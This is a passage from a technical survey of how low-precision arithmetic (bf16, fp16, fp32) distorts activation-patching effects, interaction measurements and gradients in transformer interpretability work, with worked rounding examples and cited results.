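$$\frac{\hat\Delta}{\hat G} \approx \frac{\Delta}{G} + \frac{1}{G}\left[(e_1 - e_0) - \frac{\Delta}{G}\,e_G\right]$$

When the effect is small, normalizing divides the floor by the gap, *G*. An error of 0.07 is about 2% of a gap of 3, but 23% of a gap of 0.3. When the gap is no larger than its error, the normalized score can take almost any value, positive or negative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore interprets the score only where the denominator is positive and not too small. *Encoded Early, Used Late*, whose metric is a probe's confidence, discards cases in which the two unpatched values differ by less than 0.05, which removed 20.1% of them. The paper uses this cut-off because the probe couldn't tell the two conditions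 apart in those cases. In low precision, the cut-off should also be several times the floor.

### An effect of 0.03 in three formats

Suppose patching one head raises the logit of "Mary" from 20.00 to 20.03 and leaves "John" unchanged. Numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart in bf16, so both values round to 20 and the measured effect is zero. If the logit instead starts at 20.05 and patching raises it to 20.08, the first value rounds to 20 and the second to 20.125. The measured effect is then 0.125, about four times the true effect. For a change of 0.03, the measured effect is 0.125 if a rounding boundary lies between the two logits, which happens for 24% of starting points, and zero otherwise.

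| Format of the logits | Spacing near 20 | Measured effect when the true effect is 0.03 | Typical error of a logit-difference patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.125 | 0 or 0.125 | 0.072 |
| fp16 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 or 0.0313 | 0.009 |
| fp32 | 0.0000019 | 0.03, to about five decimal places | 0.000001 |
| fp32 final projection and metric, bf16 model | 0.0000019 | 0.03 plus the error from earlier layers | depends on the model |

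The last column covers a full logit-difference patch, which uses four rounded logits. Each rounding error is spread evenly over one spacing *s* and has a standard deviation of *s*/√12, so four independent errors have a combined standard deviation of *s*/√3. The figures in the first three rows include only the error from the final rounding of the logits, as if everything before it were exact.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the total error in real logits by running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 TruthfulQA questions and comparing each configuration with fp32. The largest error among the model's 152,064 logits averaged 0.033 in fp16 and 0.26 in bf16. A patching metric uses only a couple of these logits, and their errors are usually smaller. Dividing Wu and Xu's average error norms by the square root of the vocabulary size gives a typical error per logit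 of about 0.006 in fp16 and 0.045 in bf16.

The choice of attention code mattered even more. In bf16, the basic or "eager" version rounds the attention weights before using them, while fused attention keeps them in fp32. The largest logit error averaged 2.07 for the eager version, eight times the figure for fused attention. In fp32, the two versions agreed to within 0.0001. This is awkward for interpretability, because fused code never writes out the attention weights, so a researcher who wants to read or patch them generally has to use the eager version.

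Converting rounded logits to fp32 doesn't help, since they keep their rounded values. Log-probabilities also retain the rounding pattern, because computing them subtracts the same constant from every logit. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al.) uses this pattern to infer the number formats inside commercial models, and finds bf16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and fp32 logits in Gemini 2.0.

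### Computing only the final projection in fp32

A cheaper option than running the whole model in fp32 is to leave the model in bf16, convert its last hidden state and output weights to fp32, and compute the logits and the metric from those. Let *u* be the output weights for "Mary" minus those for "John". If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the exact final hidden states, after normalization, and *E*₀ and *E*₁ are their errors, the measured effect is

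$$\hat\Delta = u \cdot (h_1 - h_0) + u \cdot (E_1 - E_0)$$

apart from a negligible fp32 error. The steps of 0.125 disappear, but the error *u* · (*E*₁ − *E*₀) from earlier layers remains. So does any switch of experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The result now has many decimal places, which can make it look more accurate than it is. The output weights also keep their bf16 rounding.

Subtracting the weights before multiplying also avoids the cancellation between two large logits. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026) show how much this order can matter in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*. They rewrote the products in a vision model's attention as differences of squares. When they rounded the large sums to bf16 before subtracting, the attention output had a relative error of 57%. Subtracting term by term inside the sum reduced the error to 14%.

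In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested an fp32 projection on generated text. They ran TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 mathematics problems in bf16 and in fp16, and the two outputs were identical for 41 problems. They examined one step in each of the other 59 cases, and in 30 of them the top two bf16 logits were exactly tied. Recomputing the projection in fp32 whenever the top two logits were within 0.001 raised the number of identical outputs to 63. Recomputing only those two logits worked as well as recomputing the whole vocabulary. In the 29 cases without a tie, the gap was larger than 0.001, and they attribute the difference in output to hidden states that had already diverged.

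Running all the arithmetic in fp32, with the weights stored in the two 16-bit formats, raised agreement to 88 of 100 cases. Du and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 to the rounding of the weights. They also estimate that the final projection causes about 97.6% of the error in the logits, but this is probably too high. They assume that each of the 2,048 products in a logit adds a bf16-sized error, whereas GPUs usually sum such products in roughly fp32. The measured gap between the hidden states was also 2.6 times their predicted value. When they ran every matrix product in FP8, switching the final projection to fp32 raised agreement by only one case in a hundred.

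Du and colleagues found that extending fp32 from the projection to the normalization just before it reduced agreement from 63 to 44. They attribute the drop to new differences that spread through the generated text. A patching experiment on a fixed prompt generates no text, so this result isn't a reason to leave the normalization in bf16.

Other evidence points to the output layer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that, during the training of a reasoning model, the training and text-generation programs gave noticeably different token probabilities. A layer-by-layer search traced most of the error to large activations in the output projection, and computing that projection in fp32 brought the probabilities into agreement.

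### The shared offset in Pythia-70M

The final projection matters most when the logits share a large offset. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so training doesn't have to keep the logits near zero. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, Salishev and colleagues found a median logit of 1,061, while the top two logits typically differed by only 0.73.

1,061 lies between 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and 2¹¹ = 2,048. With seven fraction bits, bf16 divides this interval into 128 steps, so the spacing is 1,024 / 128 = 8. The bf16 values on either side of 1,061 are 1,056 and 1,064, and logits of 1,061 and 1,061.73 both round to 1,064. Logits of 1,061 and 1,067 also both round to 1,064, although in exact arithmetic the second token is about 400 times as probable as the first. In the same interval, the spacing is 1 in fp16 and 0.00012 in fp32.

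The rounding damages the model's predictions. On the WikiText-2 text collection, its loss rose from 4.55 nats in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16, a rise in perplexity from about 95 to about 800. With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56, so storing the weights in bf16 did almost no harm. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 nats of the 2.1-nat increase to the output projection and the other 0.4 to attention. An fp32 projection would remove most of the damage but leave the errors from attention.

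A patching experiment on this model in bf16 could measure logit changes only in multiples of 8. A patch that raised the "Mary" logit by 3 would appear to raise it by 0 or 8. The researcher could at least see from the loss that something was wrong. A model with an offset of 100 would have a spacing of 0.5, which is still much too coarse for most patches but less likely to make its text look broken.

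Subtracting the offset after the logits have been rounded does not undo the rounding error. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* documents an option that removes the offset from the weights instead. It subtracts the average over the vocabulary from the output weights, which makes the logits average zero without changing the log-probabilities. The older interface does this by default and loads models in fp32. Version 3 of TransformerLens keeps the original weights unless users turn on a compatibility mode that centers them. Moving a bf16 patching script to version 3 could therefore bring back a large offset.

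### Small patches in a large residual stream

A patch can also disappear before it reaches the output. Suppose one entry of the residual stream is 20, and patching a head changes the attention output at that entry from 0.20 to 0.24. In bf16, 20.20 and 20.24 both round to 20.25, so the patch has no effect on this entry. If the attention output changes from 0.31 to 0.35, the sums round to 20.25 and 20.375, so a change of 0.04 becomes 0.125. An fp32 projection can't undo either error.

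A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of entries, and the rounding boundaries fall in different places for each. If an entry should change by *c*, and *c* is smaller than the spacing *s*, it changes by *s* with probability *c*/*s* and otherwise stays the same. The average change is still *c*, but the root-mean-square change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{s} \cdot s^2} = \sqrt{c\,s}$$

which is larger than *c*. With *c* = 0.04 and *s* = 0.125, it is 0.071. Rounding erases the patch in two thirds of such entries and triples it in the rest, so the change to the vector as a whole looks almost twice as large as it should. Smaller entries are less affected. Near 0.6, the bf16 spacing is only 0.004.

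This argument assumes that the sums fall at random between rounding boundaries, which isn't always true. When the whole attention output at an entry is below half a spacing with and without the patch, rounding removes it in both runs, and the patch has no direct effect on that entry.

In *Where to Approximate*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how bf16 inflates small interventions in transformers that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. For each of 65 scenes, they ran the model twice on the same images, replacing one operation in one of the runs with an approximation that takes less compute. They then divided the final difference between the runs by the difference just after the replacement, which gives the fraction of the intervention that remains.

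For interventions that moved the state by less than 1%, the median ratio of the fp32 result to the bf16 result was 0.35, so bf16 made the surviving effect look almost three times as large as it was. If the noise and the real effect add in quadrature, the noise was about 2.7 times as large as the real effect. For interventions of 5% or more, the ratio was 0.98. A similar threshold is plausible for language models, since Khatri found that bf16 rounding moves their hidden states by about 1%.

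These were vision models, however, and the measure was the length of a difference, which independent noise tends to increase. Noise in a logit difference can have either sign, so the effect of a single patch may look too large, too small or reversed. If a researcher ranks components by the absolute size of their effects, noise again tends to inflate the values.

A larger patch has an effect that is easier to measure above the floor, but enlarging the patch isn't a reliable solution because the model may respond differently to it. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the intervention to a half or a quarter of its size, the surviving fraction varied by less than 10% in 54 of 60 conditions. But when they doubled one intervention, the fraction rose from 0.85 to 1.25.

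### Averaging over prompts

Averaging over *N* prompts divides the noise by √*N* if the rounding errors are independent and centered on zero. In the example with logits near 20, a true effect of 0.03 comes out as 0.125 on about a quarter of the prompts and zero on the rest, so the average approaches 0.03. Zhang and Nanda averaged their indirect object identification experiments over 500 prompts. With logits near 20 in bf16, that would reduce the typical error from 0.072 to 0.003. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* supports the independence assumption for one source of noise, because the changes caused by batch size behaved like independent draws.

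For an effect to be twice the typical error of the average, a researcher would need about 23 prompts if the effect is 0.03 and about 2,300 if it is 0.003. In fp16, 36 prompts would be enough for the smaller effect, provided the activations fit within fp16's range. Its spacing is eight times smaller, which reduces the error as much as using 64 times as many prompts.

Averaging repeated runs of the same prompt doesn't reduce rounding error if every run rounds the same way. Averaging also can't remove the biased rounding that Qiu and Yao found in attention, recover a patch's effect if rounding erases it on every prompt, or correct already rounded weights. An average over 500 prompts doesn't show what a head did on one of them.

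Normalized scores need more care because dividing by a small gap between the clean and corrupted metrics magnifies the error in the effect. Suppose 499 prompts have a gap of 3 and one has a gap of 0.1. If each effect has a typical error of 0.072, that one prompt adds more variance to the average of the ratios than the other 499 combined. It is safer to average the effects and the gaps separately, then divide once.

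### Ties and rankings of components

Patching studies often rank components by their effects. Every patch on a given prompt uses the same baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts all the scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Errors in the patched runs can change the order. A baseline error can still make a helpful head look harmful by moving its score below zero.

On a single prompt with bf16 logits near 20, many heads may have scores of exactly 0 or 0.125. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns against discrete metrics such as top-*k* accuracy, which miss changes that don't cross a threshold and exaggerate those that do. Coarse rounding also makes the logit difference a discrete metric. The problem is worse for circuit discovery in 8-bit formats, since E4M3 values near 20 are 2 apart.

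Sorting software still has to put tied components in some order, often their order in the list. For attention heads, this could mean that earlier layers come first. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval*, found that such ties can reverse a comparison between models that rank passages by relevance to a query. In bf16, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B scored 75.0 and gte-multilingual-reranker-base scored 74.5. Averaged over every possible order of the tied passages, the scores were 68.4 and 74.2. The software had kept tied passages in their original order, which probably favored the relevant ones because they tended to come first in the dataset.

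Yang and colleagues then left the models in bf16 and computed only the final relevance score in fp32. The range of scores that the Qwen model could get from different tie orders shrank from 25.6 points to 1.1. The model still had a few ties because its fp32 step started from logits that were already rounded. For models that score a passage by multiplying two vectors, the range fell to zero. Their fp32 step is similar to computing a logit from a hidden state in fp32.

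Rounding noise also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. Rounding noise with the same standard deviation raises it to 0.14, so the rule will usually miss a head with a true effect of 0.12. Averaging over many prompts brings the threshold back down. For the ties that remain, a researcher can report the range of ranks each component could have, as Yang and colleagues did.

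## Joint patches and the measurement of interactions

Patching two components separately doesn't tell a researcher what happens when both change. Two heads may do the same job, for instance, so that patching either one has little effect while patching both has a large one. The interaction measures this departure from simple addition. Let *m*₀ be the metric with no patch, *m*_A and *m*_B the metrics after each single patch, and *m*_AB the metric after both. Then

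$$I = m_{AB} - m_A - m_B + m_0$$

Suppose the unpatched logit difference is 3.0. Patching head A lowers it to 2.5, patching head B lowers it to 2.7, and patching both lowers it to 2.0. The single effects add up to −0.8, but the joint effect is −1.0, so the interaction is −0.2.

### Four rounded terms and a smaller signal

If each metric has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the interaction has a typical error of 2σ, compared with 1.4σ for the effect of one patch. When each metric is the difference between two logits near 20, the final rounding alone gives the interaction a typical error of 0.10 in bf16 and 0.013 in fp16.

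Rounding can also produce an interaction where none exists. Suppose a logit is 20.00 without patches, 20.05 after either patch alone and 20.10 after both, so the effects add exactly. In bf16, 20.05 rounds to 20 and 20.10 rounds to 20.125, so the measured interaction is 0.125.

Meanwhile, the true interaction shrinks quickly as the patches get smaller. Let δ_A and δ_B be the changes that the two patches make at full strength, and scale both by *t*. For a smooth metric, subtracting the single-patch terms removes everything that depends on one patch alone, which leaves

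$$I(t) \approx t^2 \, \delta_A^{\top} H \, \delta_B$$

Here *H* holds the metric's second derivatives, which describe how its slope along one change depends on the other change. Second-order corrections to attribution patching use the same derivatives. Halving both patches roughly halves their separate effects but quarters the interaction, while the rounding error of the full outputs doesn't shrink. If a program rounds only the changes from the unpatched run, its error shrinks in proportion to *t*, which is still slower than the interaction's *t*².

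The table shows the problem for fp16 logits near 20, if a patch has an effect of 0.8 at full strength and the interaction is 0.2:

| Patch strength | Effect of one patch | Typical error as a share of it | Interaction | Typical error as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1% | 0.2 | 6% |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.0125 | 102% |
| 1/16 | 0.05 | 18% | 0.0008 | 1,600% |

### Interactions inside ordinary patching scores

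Researchers who never patch two heads at once still have interactions in their results. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare the two directions of patching. One restores a component's clean activation in the corrupted run. The other puts its corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much the metric falls. If *M* is the component, the second score minus the first is

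$$\text{INT} = m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corr} \mid M_{\text{clean}}) - m(\text{clean} \mid M_{\text{corr}}) + m(\text{corr})$$

This is the same four-run difference, with the change in the rest of the model acting as the second patch.

The interaction can be as large as the effects. GPT-2 small's Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output. On 1,000 pairs of indirect object identification prompts, restoring one of these heads in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in the clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281. The head ranked first of 144 in one direction and twelfth in the other. Heads that detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. They did almost nothing in the corrupted run because the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name.

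Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance the rest of the model moves, and the largest curvature of the metric between the four runs. When they kept the prompts fixed and varied the strength of a head's patch, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to that strength. Prompts that differ by a single word keep both distances small. On a subject–verb agreement task with such prompts, patching in the two directions gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, where the corrupted prompts were quite different from the originals, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Closely matched prompts therefore make single-patch scores easier to interpret, but they leave very little interaction to measure above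 the rounding error.

Groups of heads interact too. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit, by replacing their outputs with corrupted ones, lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, about 2.5 logits less than the sum of the separate effects. An interaction that large can be measured reliably in any 16-bit format. But across 36 pairs of individual heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions ranging in size from 0.004 to 0.503 logits. With bf16 logits near 20, rounding the final logits would leave a typical error of 0.003 even after averaging over 1,000 prompts, nearly as large as the smallest of these interactions. Measuring an interaction among three components takes eight runs, and each further component doubles the number of runs and multiplies the random error by about 1.4.

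### A comparison lost in float32 noise

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, measured an interaction so small that fp32 precision limited the measurement. They paired Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small with S-Inhibition heads, which sit earlier and make the Name Movers attend less to the repeated name. Patching an S-Inhibition head alone lets the Name Mover recompute its output, so the terms for the interaction come from two more runs. One patches the S-Inhibition head while holding the Name Mover at its original output, and the other sets both outputs.

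Kadu and colleagues also tried to avoid the extra runs by fitting a cubic polynomial to the single patches. Its predictions of the interaction had a typical error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time.

The measured interaction had a median size of 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the Name Mover's typical effect. With logits near 20, final rounding in fp16 would produce errors nearly twice that size, and final rounding in bf16 would produce errors about fourteen times that size. The experiment doesn't measure how S-Inhibition changes what the Name Mover writes, because it forces that output.

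In a replication on 24 new prompts, Kadu and colleagues estimated the fp32 floor by running everything again in reverse order with a batch size of 7 instead of 16. They required each interaction to exceed ten times its own floor. All 281 measurements on the published head pairs passed, but only 111 of 268 passed when they replaced the S-Inhibition heads with early heads that have no known role in the task. The median interaction was 0.012 logits for the published pairs and 0.00023 for the controls, a fiftyfold difference. They left the comparison unresolved, rather than reporting it as evidence for the circuit, because most of the controls were too close to the floor. They add that the early heads differ from the S-Inhibition heads in depth as well as in role.

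### The Finite Interaction Lens

One way to address this problem is to use higher precision everywhere. Another is to arrange the arithmetic so that the four runs share their errors, which then cancel. *Finite Interaction Lens* (Fujisawa, 2026) tries this on Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images.

In the synthetic test, each image shows four colored panels, and the model must name the color of one. Patch A inserts the change in hidden states caused by recoloring that panel, and patch B does the same for another panel. Each patch has eight strengths from 0 to 1, which gives 64 combinations, including 49 where both strengths are above 0. The output is the model's separate probabilities of answering red, green, blue, yellow and anything else.

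The method acts on the input to a matrix product. Let *H*₀ be this input in the unpatched run, *H*_A and *H*_B the inputs after the single patches, and *H*_AB the input after both. Fujisawa splits them into a native part *H*₀, two single components and a mixed component:

$$A = H_A - H_0, \qquad B = H_B - H_0, \qquad C = H_{AB} - H_A - H_B + H_0$$

so that *H*_AB = *H*₀ + *A* + *B* + *C*. The mixed component exists because earlier attention and normalization steps have already combined the patches nonlinearly. The program multiplies each part by the weights separately. The native part stays in fp32. The single components get a more accurate form of bf16 multiplication, which splits each number into a rounded value and a remainder and adds up several products. The mixed component gets one ordinary bf16 product. The program then stores the results for *A* and *B* and reuses them in every combination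 that contains them.

The proof that this helps takes one line. Call the errors in the four products *e*₀, *e*_A, *e*_B and *e*_C. If the program forms and adds the parts exactly, the joint run has all four errors, each single run has its own error plus *e*₀, and the unpatched run has only *e*₀. The error of the interaction is then

$$(e_0 + e_A + e_B + e_C) - (e_0 + e_A) - (e_0 + e_B) + e_0 = e_C$$

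Only the error from the mixed component remains, and this component is about as small as the product of the two patches. If the program rounds *A* + *B* + *C* as a single vector, the rounding error has no fixed relation to the errors in the single runs and may not cancel.

Exact cancellation requires reusing the same numbers. When Fujisawa ran copies of the same unpatched or singly patched state separately in fp32, the copies differed after normalization in 91 of 116 groups, by up to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The next nonlinear function also breaks the cancellation, because patch B changes its slope. Fujisawa bounds the uncancelled error by the error in one component times the change the other patch makes, so it stays small when both patches are small.

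The predictions held in a small random network that used bf16 for the inputs to its matrix products and fp64 for everything else. For weak patches, the interaction error was proportional to *t* with independent rounding (log-log slope 0.99) and to *t*² with shared components (1.99). Adding a large random mixed component removed the advantage of sharing, which then gave a slightly larger error than independent rounding.

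### Results on Qwen3-VL, and what they are worth

For the main tests, Fujisawa approximated two matrix products in the feedforward network of one block and left the rest of the model in fp32. The fairest control uses the same nominal number of bf16 products and treats single patches in the same accurate way, but rounds each joint run independently. The table gives the mean squared error of the interactions against an fp32 reference.

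| Arithmetic | 16 synthetic image families | 4 COCO photographs, two questions each | 4 COCO photographs, six region pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bf16 product per change | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Control | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Finite Interaction Lens | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Multi-product bf16 throughout | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² |
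| fp32, different execution schedule | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 7.0 × 10⁻¹² | 3.0 × 10⁻¹² |

The lens cut the control's squared error by 94.4% on the synthetic images and by 99.85% and 99.35% on the two sets of photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. On the synthetic images, the typical error fell by a factor of about four, from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ in probability. A single photograph accounted for 99.6% of the absolute reduction in squared error in the first COCO set, and another accounted for 94.5% in the second. Without those two photographs, the squared error still fell by 97% and 99.6%.

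In the region-pair test, the two methods gave bit-for-bit identical outputs for the unpatched and singly patched runs, so the whole difference came from the joint runs. It is less certain that cancellation explains this difference, because the lens also rounds a different vector in the joint runs, *C* instead of *A* + *B* + *C*, and a small change is usually easier to represent accurately than a large one. At the final output of the synthetic tests, the gain appeared as smaller errors in the individual runs, not as stronger cancellation between them. Sharing without the more accurate single components improved 11 of the 16 families but raised the mean error by 22% over ordinary bf16 products.

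The main argument against the method, also in the table, is that multi-product bf16 on every patched run is simpler and had a lower total error in all three tests, by a factor of thirteen on the synthetic images. The lens needs 77 matrix-row products and the alternative needs 126, but splitting and reassembling the inputs took up the time this saved. The lens took about a millisecond longer on a synthetic query of 1.67 seconds, and the times were almost equal in the other tests.

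The extra accuracy also didn't change any decision. Fujisawa used each method to pick the combination of patch strengths with the largest interaction, for every pairing of the 16 synthetic families and five outputs. All thirteen methods, including the one with a single bf16 product per change, gave the same 80 choices as the reference. In a second task, eleven methods all correctly identified the pair of image regions that interacted most in each of four photographs. The winning candidates were usually far ahead. For the single-product method, the median lead in the first task was about 38 times the lead that would guarantee the right choice.

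This is good evidence that a researcher looking for the strongest interaction can tolerate some bf16 rounding, but weaker evidence about a model that runs entirely in bf16. The rounding here affected only two products in one block, and within those it applied only to the change from an unpatched fp32 run. In an earlier test with four approximated feedforward networks, the same single-product method was off by 0.013 on one probability, more than Fujisawa's tolerance of 0.01.

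### Float32 floors and float64 references

Fp32 measurements also have a numerical floor. According to Fujisawa, Baligar's *Float32-Induced Distortion in Activation Patching* (*Computation*, 2026) identifies floating-point floors in measured pair interactions and argues for higher-precision references. Fujisawa also cites Baligar's warning that a repeatable result can still be systematically inaccurate.

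The false interaction of 0.125 in the bf16 example recurs on every run because a deterministic program always rounds the same four numbers in the same way. Rounding in fp32 can cause the same kind of error, but a much smaller one.

Changing the batch size is a better test, but it misses any error that the runs share. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) describes one source of such errors in DistilGPT-2. When the inputs to a matrix product are mostly positive, as they are after the nonlinear function in a feedforward network, errors from rounding to nearest can be biased in one direction and add up to a large drift. Much of the feedforward noise shifted all the logits together, and a logit difference would remove that shift, but noise from the output projection changed the differences between logits. The floor that Kadu and colleagues measured by changing the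 batch size is therefore best treated as a minimum. A higher true floor would further support their decision to leave the comparison unresolved, but it would make the 281 passes somewhat less certain.

A reference has to be more accurate than the results it is used to check, and fp32 isn't accurate enough for the last two rows of the Qwen table. Two fp32 calculations that differed only in their execution schedule disagreed about as much as multi-product bf16 disagreed with the reference, and slightly more in the region-pair test. Fujisawa had turned TF32 off, so its lower precision doesn't explain the disagreement. Fp32 therefore can't be used to measure the multi-product method's accuracy at that level, and Fujisawa accepts that interactions this small need a more precise reference for the whole calculation after the patch.

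Double precision (fp64) has 52 fraction bits and a unit roundoff of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, half a billion times smaller than that of fp32. In Fujisawa's small network, the fp32 interaction error, measured against fp64, stopped falling at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. Making both patches a thousand times weaker would shrink an interaction of 0.01 to 10⁻⁸, which is smaller than that error but far larger than fp64 rounding error. Checking one interaction takes four fp64 forward passes with the same patch values. Converting the stored weights to fp64 doesn't change their values, so the fp64 results still apply to the same model.

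## Gradients computed in bfloat16 and float16

The precision floors in the last two sections come from subtracting nearly equal outputs, so they don't apply to gradients. But the backward pass has its own numerical problems. On long prompts in some current models, the bf16 gradient is almost unrelated to the fp32 gradient.

### Two sources of error

Let *h*_ℓ be the hidden states entering layer ℓ, and let the layer compute *h*_{ℓ+1} = *f*_ℓ(*h*_ℓ). If the metric *m* depends on the final hidden states *h*_L, the chain rule gives its gradient at layer ℓ as a product:

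$$g_\ell = \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_\ell} = J_\ell(h_\ell)^{\top} J_{\ell+1}(h_{\ell+1})^{\top} \cdots J_{L-1}(h_{L-1})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_L}$$

Each *J* is a layer's matrix of partial derivatives, evaluated at the hidden states from that run. The program starts with the vector on the right and multiplies it by one matrix at a time, working down through the layers.

If the run has slightly wrong hidden states *h̃* and the backward arithmetic adds a rounding error *r* at each layer, the error *e* in the gradient is, to first order,

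$$e_\ell \approx J_\ell^{\top} e_{\ell+1} + \left[J_\ell(\tilde h_\ell) - J_\ell(h_\ell)\right]^{\top} g_{\ell+1} + r_\ell$$

The term with *e*_{ℓ+1} is the error passed down from the layers above. The bracketed term is the error from taking derivatives at the wrong hidden states, and even exact arithmetic in the backward pass would not remove it.

Suppose a layer computes (*x* − 20)² from a hidden state *x*. The slope is 2(*x* − 20), which is 0.16 at *x* = 20.08. In bf16, *x* rounds to 20.125 and the slope becomes 0.25, even if the program does the rest of the calculation in fp64. The 0.2% error in *x* causes a 56% error in the slope because the slope is badly conditioned near *x* = 20. At *x* = 40.08, which bf16 rounds to 40, a similar relative error in *x* changes the slope by only 0.4%.

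A researcher can separate error in the hidden states from error in the backward arithmetic by saving the hidden states from the 16-bit run and repeating only the backward pass in fp32. If the gradient changes a lot, the backward arithmetic caused the error. If it hardly changes but still differs from the gradient of a full fp32 run, the error came from the hidden states.

### Underflow and loss scaling in float16

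The best-known error in backward arithmetic is underflow in fp16. According to PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision package*, an operation with fp16 inputs in the forward pass produces fp16 gradients in the backward pass. The smallest positive fp16 number is 2⁻²⁴, and any gradient with a magnitude below half of that becomes zero.

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, recorded the activation gradients of an object detector, Multibox SSD, during fp32 training. Many values were too small for fp16 to represent, while much of its range went unused. The detector failed to train in fp16, but multiplying its gradients by 8 brought its accuracy to 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in fp32. Training therefore needed the gradients with magnitudes between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴, but not smaller ones.

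Narang and colleagues scaled the gradients by multiplying the loss by a constant *S* before the backward pass. The backward pass is linear in the vector it starts from, so every gradient in the model becomes *S* times larger. For example, fp16 stores a gradient entry of 2 × 10⁻⁸ as zero. Multiplying the loss by 65,536 first makes the entry 0.00131, which fp16 stores to within 0.03%. Dividing by 65,536 then recovers 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the entry must be converted to fp32 first because the result would underflow again in fp16.

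A scale that is too large makes the biggest gradients overflow, so training programs adjust it as they run. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes the standard procedure, which raises the scale after a number of steps without an overflow and lowers it as soon as one occurs.

Loss scaling also works for attributions if the researcher scales the metric instead of the loss. All the scores grow by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change even if the researcher forgets to divide by that factor afterward. Scaling matters more for metrics with small gradients at the logits. A logit difference has gradient entries of 1 and −1 there, while the log-probability of a token that the model already considers 99.99% likely has entries no larger than 0.0001 in magnitude.

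Bf16 has a wider range than fp16, so it seldom needs loss scaling. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) presents this as one of the format's main advantages. Bf16 would store the entry of 2 × 10⁻⁸ with an error of at most 0.4%. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, fp16 instructions lose very small inputs, so PyTorch's backward pass converts fp16 inputs to bf16 by default before multiplying them. A gradient labeled fp16 on that hardware may therefore be only as precise as a bf16 one.

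Loss scaling can't add fraction bits or correct errors in the hidden states. It also helps little with models whose activations exceed fp16's range in the forward pass, as Gemma 3's do. According to PyTorch's documentation, most models pretrained in bf16 can't operate within fp16's range, and their gradients tend to overflow rather than underflow.

### Rounding in the attention gradient

Bf16 has plenty of range, but some steps of the backward pass depend on digits that it drops. Write an attention head's score for the key *k*_j as *s*_j = α *q* · *k*_j, where *q* is the query and α is a constant. Let *d*_j be the gradient of the metric with respect to *s*_j. Raising all the scores equally leaves the softmax unchanged, so the *d*_j must add up to exactly zero. The gradient for the query is

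$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial q} = \alpha \sum_j d_j k_j$$

Because the *d*_j sum to zero, any part shared by all the keys cancels in the gradient. If a program rounds each *d*_j to bf16 first, the rounded values may no longer sum to zero, which leaves some of the shared part in the gradient.

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four keys whose first entry is always 65,536. The exact values of *d* are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, which sum to 0. Bf16 rounds the first to 1 and stores the others exactly, so the sum becomes −3/1024. With α = 1/8, the first entry of the query's gradient comes out as −24 instead of 0.

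Chen and colleagues found the error while training a 450-million-parameter model with FlashAttention-3. After 25 billion tokens, the gradient began to grow, eventually a thousandfold. They froze the model and recomputed the attention gradients of two layers in fp32, keeping the forward pass bit-identical. This reduced the norm of the whole model's gradient by a factor of more than 100. Part of the error came from the saved attention output, which the backward pass reuses and which Qiu and Yao had already linked to training failures. After they repaired the forward calculation, the query gradients still had a median error of 219% against an fp64 reference. Subtracting the leftover sum reduced this to 0.34%, about the same error as computing the attention in fp32.

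The error becomes severe when the key vectors are much longer than the distances between them and nearly all the attention goes to one key. By 33.6 billion tokens, 99.4% of the queries in the worse of the two layers had more than 99.9% of their attention on a single key. When the same model was trained with accurate gradients, no query in that layer did, and the bf16 error in the layer's query gradient was about 12%. That is about thirty times the largest rounding error of a single bf16 number, though it was measured on only two documents. Many fully trained language models also have attention sinks, but these measurements don't show how large the error is in those models.

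### Flips at an activation boundary

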